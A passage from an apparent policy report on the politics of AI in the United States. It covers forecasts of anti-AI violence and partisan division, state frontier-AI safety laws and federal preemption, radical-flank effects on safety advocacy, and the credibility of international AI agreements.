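The first result doesn't depend much on which incidents count. It would be 82% if two attacks counted and 99% if seven did. The estimates for fatal attacks are much less reliable because the data contain no fatal attacks, so the prior largely determines them. After one year without a death, the equally defensible prior Gamma(1, 0) gives 50% instead of 29%.

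Another approach is to multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each one kills. If there were three attacks a year and one in twenty were fatal, the chance of a death within a year would be 14%. But the fatality rate varies widely between attackers. The Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts carried out hundreds of attacks without killing anyone, while three of Ted Kaczynski's 16 bombs killed people. At Kaczynski's rate, three attacks a year would mean a 43% chance of a death. The estimate therefore depends on what kind of attacker to expect, which forecasters have to judge separately.

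Attacks also inspire other attacks, so the assumption that they are independent is wrong. Suppose there are three attacks a year on average. If they are independent, the chance of a year with none is 5%. If they always come in groups of three, with one group a year on average, the chance of a year with none is 37%. Clustering therefore makes both quiet years and very violent years more likely. If the three attacks in the table were really one attack and two imitations, the forecaster has only one independent event to count, and the chance of another outbreak the next year is 65% rather than 91%.

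Copycat attacks raise the risk above its yearly average in the weeks after an attack. If each attack inspired half an attack on average, every original attack would lead to one more in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). If each inspired one or more, the violence would keep growing until something changed, such as more arrests or less publicity. A few incidents are not enough to estimate how many attacks each one inspires.

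### A worked example: a cleavage

This example, also illustrative, estimates the chance that the United States will have a cleavage over AI by 2036 along one path with three steps: AI becomes highly salient, then the parties diverge over it, and then lasting organisations form around the division. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
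|---|---|---|
| High salience | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Party divergence, given high salience | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lasting organisations, given both | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The higher estimates are only 0.2 above the cautious ones at each step, but the final probability is more than twice as large. So two people could roughly agree about every step and still disagree about the conclusion. Both results are within the wide range consistent with the earlier technology disputes.

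A single cause could also affect all three steps. Mass layoffs would make AI more salient, give the parties something to fight about and help organisations recruit. If there were a one-in-four chance of such layoffs, and the higher estimates applied only if they happened, the overall probability would be 21%.

The calculation leaves out other paths, so the true chance could be higher. For example, a cleavage could begin with local fights over data centers and never become a leading national issue. The calculation also has no separate step for a shared identity, which a cleavage requires. If lasting organisations produced a shared identity only half the time, both results would halve.

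### How older forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's politics have a worse record than forecasts of the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training run. But he also expected far more AI propaganda, AI systems that would change people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. None of these happened to the extent he predicted. Nardo argues that researchers can project computing power from past trends, but have no similar trend for predicting how Democrats will think about human extinction.

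Scott Alexander made the opposite mistake in 2023, when he gave only a 20% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by 2028. In December 2025 he conceded he was wrong, citing a survey in which people chose from a list of issues. After his concession, Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* showed an 80% chance. It had about 2,500 traders, far more than the other questions, but its rule is even looser, since Alexander will decide the result from some combination of election talk, interest-group money and general political conversation.

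One user objected that if people had to name an issue unprompted, perhaps 1% would name AI, 5% climate change and 10% abortion. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, technology, the environment and abortion each got 1%. By that measure AI already matched the other two issues, but only because so few people named them.

Stratfor's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) predicted that some people harmed by AI would turn to violence. The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco came less than seven months later, although nobody has shown that either attacker had lost anything because of AI. The forecast gave no number or deadline, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. It deserves some credit for anticipating violence but is little help in estimating how much to expect.

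Political insiders judged the 2026 midterms fairly well. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The pre-election poll in EconoTimes put these issues in the same order. However, the staff may not have foreseen how many local measures against data centers would pass.

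McGuire makes the boldest current forecast in *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because the leading models will by then be 250 times more capable than in 2026. But the 2025 panel overestimated public concern even though it predicted several measures of AI's capabilities well. McGuire needs evidence that voters will notice the change and blame or credit AI for it.

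### Which new evidence should change an estimate

The table starts from the cautious estimate of 15% for an American cleavage by 2036. Each row changes one or two of the three steps. The thresholds and the size of the changes are judgements, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

| When to check | Evidence | Latest figure | How the 15% should change |
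|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 27% | To 18% if the share reaches 40%, or 13% if it falls back to 20% |
| Autumn 2027 | Gap between the parties on whether AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 22 points | To 21% if it reaches 35 points, or 9% if it falls below 10 |
| January 2028 | Americans who name AI or technology as the most important problem (Gallup) | 1% | To 20% if the share reaches 5%, or 10% if it is still 1% |
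| Summer 2028 | A presidential nominee who made AI a main theme | None yet | To 25% |
| Autumn 2029, if a Democrat is president | Gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 24 points | To 21% if Democrats are still at least 15 points more worried, or 6% if Republicans have become the more worried party |

The first figure comes from Saad and the last from YouGov. The row on presidential nominees is based on a suggestion in GZERO Media. That row has the largest upward effect because such a nominee could divide the parties and leave an organisation behind.

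Some of these changes overlap. Poll questions about workers' fears and about the most important problem both measure salience, so a forecaster should not count both in full. Salience and the party gap are separate steps, so changes in them can be combined. If the share of people naming technology as the most important problem in Gallup's poll reached 5% and the party gap reached 35 points, the estimate would rise to 28%.

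For violence, the Poisson formula gives how much new events would change the estimates. After three attacks in the first year, three more in 2027 would raise the chance of another attack the following year only from 91% to 93%, while a year with none would lower it to 76%. A first fatal attack in 2027 would have a much larger effect, raising the estimated chance of another death the following year from 29% to 46%, while a second year without one would lower it to 18%. If two attacks came within a few weeks of each other, the second should be given less weight, because it would be more likely to be a copycat attack.

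## How would such a conflict change AI safety governance?

A political conflict over AI could change safety law long before it became a lasting political divide. Public pressure could help stronger laws pass, but party division could block or reverse them. Voters could also draw politicians' attention towards data centers and away from the models that run in them. Fear of violence could make companies and officials disclose less.

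### What public pressure can add

Experts can tell legislators what a safety law should contain, but angry voters give them a stronger reason to defy a rich industry. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating American drug companies in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. That July, newspapers reported that an official had blocked the American sale of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. By October, Congress had unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove a drug worked before selling it.

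No AI disaster has yet had a comparable effect, but three states, including California, have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In 2024 California's legislature approved an earlier bill, SB 1047, which, according to CalMatters (2024), would have required companies that spent $100 million training a model to test whether it could enable critical harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened an expert working group. In September 2025 he signed the narrower SB 53, which, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

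New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws make the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires annual outside audits of whether a company has kept to its own plan (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

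The table uses vote counts from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The counts are not broken down by party, but subtracting the number of Democrats in the chamber from the votes in favour gives the minimum number of Republican supporters.

| Vote | For and against | Republicans in the chamber | Fewest who can have voted for it |
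|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 10 | 7 |
| California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 20 | 0 |
| California Senate, final vote, September 2025 | 29–8 | 10 | 0 |
| New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 22 | 17 |
| Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | 19 | 12 |
| Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 | 40 | 32 |

Republicans in New York and Illinois clearly supported these laws in large numbers, but California's final votes could have followed party lines. At most seven of the 20 Republicans in the Assembly voted against the bill, but 14 members did not vote. A bill there needs a majority of all members, so not voting has much the same effect as opposing it. Democrats also controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so we can't tell from the votes what Republicans would do if they set the agenda.

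Public pressure probably did not produce these laws. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem at the time, and California's law came from an expert report. The public also did too little to protect the bills from lobbying. In California, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature passed its bill despite what City & State New York (2025) called intense, last-minute lobbying by technology companies, but then weakened it. According to PRIA, the original version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required companies to have safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before releasing a model. The replacement text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million and relies mainly on disclosure and on companies following their own plans.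 It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also found that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This suggests that experts can already get modest laws passed, and that public pressure would matter most for stronger ones. Such pressure may already have helped in Illinois, which added compulsory audits after AI had become more prominent. But its legislators also had two existing laws to copy, which made their work easier.

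### Washington against the states

Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and their own party has often stopped them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from Trump's budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Republicans then left the proposal out of the annual defense bill, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier describe the order as defying voters in both Democratic and Republican states.

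In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious attempt at a national law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It said that a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

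In July, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, had criticised the draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases praised the new bill's narrower override and strong auditing rules. The argument over the draft seems to have improved the bill, but it did not get a law passed. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

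Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A national AI law in that period would therefore need support from both parties. If AI became as partisan as climate policy, such a law probably wouldn't pass. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the elections could still bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they won't end the patchwork of state laws.

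Deadlock in Congress is not always bad for safety, because state laws remain in force when Congress does nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. A safety group that expects Congress to override stronger state laws with a weak federal one may prefer no federal law. But states can't negotiate with China or control chip exports, and their laws on frontier AI depend on a few legislatures.

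Whether a policy survives a change of government depends partly on its legal form. Trump could revoke Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office because it was an executive order, not a law. Laws are more durable, even partisan ones. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress still failed to repeal it in 2017. An administration that opposes a law can decline to enforce it but can't easily remove it. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government with a majority can pass a safety law without the opposition's support, so deadlock is less likely, but the next government could also repeal that law more easily.

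State laws may already have affected what companies ask for. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI may simply prefer one modest national law to the risk of stricter state ones, but even then the states had given it a reason to bargain.

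### Would data centers crowd out frontier models?

Politicians who want to respond to public anger about AI have good reason to restrict data centers before they restrict models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A data center has an address, a developer and a public hearing, and its neighbours may blame it for their electricity bills. There is no local site or hearing where people can object to a dangerous model, and most people will never see any evidence of the danger.

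Kefauver's drug bill shows that public anger can change what a law says as well as its chances of passing. Kefauver mainly wanted to lower drug prices, but the public was alarmed about unsafe drugs, and the final law did little about prices. Anger over electricity bills could likewise produce a strict law on who pays for power lines that doesn't address dangerous AI models.

Researchers have argued for years over whether attention to some AI risks distracts people from others. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how other researchers objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some people worried about extinction replied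 that concentrating on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is encouraging for safety groups, though the experiments did not test whether news about data centers makes people less worried about dangerous models. Legislators' time is also more limited than the public's capacity for worry. If 11 AI bills are waiting for a vote in the House, a twelfth on data centers could delay the rest.

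The record so far doesn't show that opposition to data centers has drawn political attention away from frontier models. Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws in the same year as the data center backlash. Local campaigns may also help safety groups by introducing them to people who already know how to get residents to council meetings.

### Violence as a reason for secrecy

Outsiders can judge how safely a company works only if it discloses test results, accidents and the names of the people responsible. After an attack, a company has a good reason to hide some of this. Several health insurers removed their executives' names and photographs from their websites after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Local officials who receive threats may also prefer to discuss a data center in private.

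The history of animal research in Britain shows that secrecy adopted under threat can outlast the threat, though it can be reversed. Animal rights extremists attacked laboratories and threatened scientists, especially in the 1990s and early 2000s, and many universities responded by avoiding public discussion of animal experiments for years. In 2014, after the violence had declined, dozens of organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research and promised to explain what they did.

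New York's law allows companies similar caution. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect public safety, its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. The state will publish anonymous summaries from 2028, but must leave out anything that would endanger public safety. Most of these rules have ordinary justifications, since a detailed account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards could help the next person do it. The legislature did not write the rules in response to the April 2026 attacks, but a company that feared arson could use their wording to hide more than it needed to.

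To limit abuse, the law also requires the company to describe and justify what it has removed, so far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Attackers want different information from what safety researchers need. A company can conceal home addresses and building plans while still publishing how often its model deceived testers, so regulators should be sceptical if it cites violence as a reason to withhold test results.

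### Do extreme tactics help or hurt moderates?

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderate ones. Extreme members could raise that support by making moderates look reasonable, or lower it by making the whole movement look dangerous. Experiments have found both effects, partly because they measured support for different groups.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, which was either moderate or radical. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, even though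 its description had not changed. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported movements less if their members blocked roads, vandalised property or did other things that seemed harmful or very disruptive. Participants thought such actions immoral and identified less with the people who took them. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. The dilemma is that the same actions attract publicity and put pressure on institutions.

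These results suggest that StopAI's blockades could reduce support for StopAI and for restrictions on AI, while making PauseAI look more reasonable by comparison. PauseAI could therefore gain members as its cause became less popular. The contrast would help PauseAI only if the public could tell the groups apart. In the experiments, participants read descriptions of separate groups, with no opponent trying to link them. But the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had once joined a group that wants to pause AI, so that group had practical as well as moral reasons to condemn the attack quickly.

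The best evidence on real violence comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, drew sympathetic coverage and put civil rights on the agenda. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near these protests. Violence by protesters shifted coverage and political debate towards crime and public order.

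To test whether violence itself changed votes, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination. Rain kept people indoors, so wetter places had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to their politics. Wasow estimates that the riots moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. But Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools, partly because it brought new Democratic voters to the polls.

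Opponents of AI have done nothing on the scale of the 1968 riots, so Wasow's estimates can't be applied directly to two attacks on homes. The shift in attention towards public order is a more useful warning. After April 2026, police reports about "anti-tech extremism" drew attention to AI's critics instead of its developers. Yet public unease about AI was still widespread that autumn, and data centers lost nearly every local vote. The attacks evidently didn't turn the public in favour of the industry, though a fatal attack might have a larger effect.

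### Should safety advocates take sides?

Many safety advocates want to keep AI out of party politics. They argue that if the public sees safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans will oppose it regardless of the evidence, and Congress will do nothing. They would rather have allies in both parties and avoid language that one side associates with the other. Attacks on "elites", for instance, may appeal to populists on the right but alarm many liberals.

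Others think AI will become political whatever a few safety groups want, because it affects jobs, schools, war and the distribution of wealth. Since many AI investors have allied themselves with Trump, these advocates expect opposition to form on the left, with or without safety experts. They favour joining it early, especially through unions, which have far more members than any safety group. They fear that otherwise people who dislike AI but doubt it can become very powerful will write the left's AI policies. Some who also expect the left to oppose the industry conclude instead that safety groups should spend their effort on conservatives, since the left's opposition will form anyway.

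Bristow and colleagues give a reason to resist a split into two camps, even if some politicization is inevitable. They cite research finding that sorting people into opposed groups makes destructive conflict more likely. When opinions cut across groups, each side has "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea is persuasive because it is unexpected. Steve Bannon may be one for some Republicans when he criticizes AI.

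The disagreement depends partly on where advocates want a law. In a state where one party controls the government, a partisan campaign may be enough. In Congress it probably isn't, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto, so advocates who want a national law before 2029 need Republicans. The disagreement also depends on how soon advocates expect dangerous AI. Those who expect it within three years may accept a partisan policy that the next president could reverse, but those who expect it in twenty years need rules that survive several changes of government.

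There is more evidence for the non-partisan strategy than its critics acknowledge. Republicans voted for safety laws in New York and Illinois and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but none of those votes required them to oppose Trump in a national fight. Conservative and progressive advocates could also each focus on persuading people who share their politics, so that nobody has to pretend to hold views they don't. That would preserve contacts in both parties even if the public debate became partisan.

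### Can hostile language itself raise the risk?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, thinks some campaigners are making catastrophe more likely by the way they talk about their opponents. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026) distinguishes conflict from enmity. People in a conflict can still look for a solution that benefits both sides, while enemies generally don't. Promoting enmity means telling people that two groups are enemies in a way that makes them more likely to become enemies. Privately telling one colleague that two leaders hate each other does this a little, but telling a leader in a widely read post that a rival wants to destroy them does it much more.

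Critch argues that enmity can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. Groups that believe they must destroy each other to get what they want are more likely to try than groups that expect to reach a deal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose seeking an agreement takes a company 1 unit of effort and reaching one is worth 10. The company should try whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will agree. If hostile rhetoric lowers its estimate from 30% to 5%, it stops trying, and the rival takes its silence as proof of bad faith.

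As a public example of promoting enmity, Critch cites a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of extinction from AI, warned the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that AI leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch guesses that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity to some degree, but he bases this largely on private conversations. He suggests asking such people, without threatening punishment, whether their words will help resolve the conflict.

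Readers objected that enmity may already exist on one side, so a group that refuses to recognise an enemy leaves itself open to attack. Some argued that people building something that could kill everyone have to be stopped, and that no compromise with them is possible. Another reader thought that avoiding the subject would distort the truth. To this reader, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to be on very bad terms, and policymakers who didn't know that might make plans that relied on the two cooperating.

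Six months later, Altman publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. This is evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety despite their hostility, though it doesn't prove that the two trust each other. It also supports one part of Critch's case, because companies can agree on a common pace only if each thinks the others might keep to it.

One defender of Critch's argument suggested a compromise in which campaigners say that someone is doing a terrible thing without calling the person evil or beyond persuasion. Researchers who might reconsider their work if told it is dangerous have little reason to listen if they are called murderers. Critch claims only that promoting enmity is one way to increase risk, and he admits that the benefits of open debate may sometimes outweigh the added risk, though nobody has measured the risk or the benefits.

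### Would a divided country be a less reliable partner?

An international agreement to limit AI would have to survive American elections. A president can join many agreements without Congress, but the next president can leave just as easily. Barack Obama agreed to a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. A formal treaty is harder to abandon politically but needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If one party held 53 seats and every senator voted, at least 14 senators from outside that party would have to support the treaty.

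Foreign governments and voters can see these reversals. In a survey experiment reported in *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy*, Myrick (2022) found that drawing British people's attention to American polarization harmed their view of the United States as a partner. Chinese leaders would have more reason than the British to doubt the United States, since the two countries are not allies and each American party accuses the other of being too soft on China.

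Political division doesn't always prevent reliable agreements. In December 2010, weeks after a bitter election, the Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26. Trump kept to it throughout his first term, and Biden extended it. A treaty that wins support from both parties in a divided country may be more credible than one from a united country, because foreign governments can see that the opposition accepts it.

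The terms of an AI agreement would also determine how much an American withdrawal could hurt other countries. If the United States and China had both paused large training runs but kept their chips, either could resume when the other left, and neither would have fallen far behind. If China had destroyed its chips in exchange for an American promise, a new president could break that promise and leave China badly exposed. China would therefore be more likely to accept an agreement that started with inspections and a reversible pause, at least until both American parties had shown they would keep to it.
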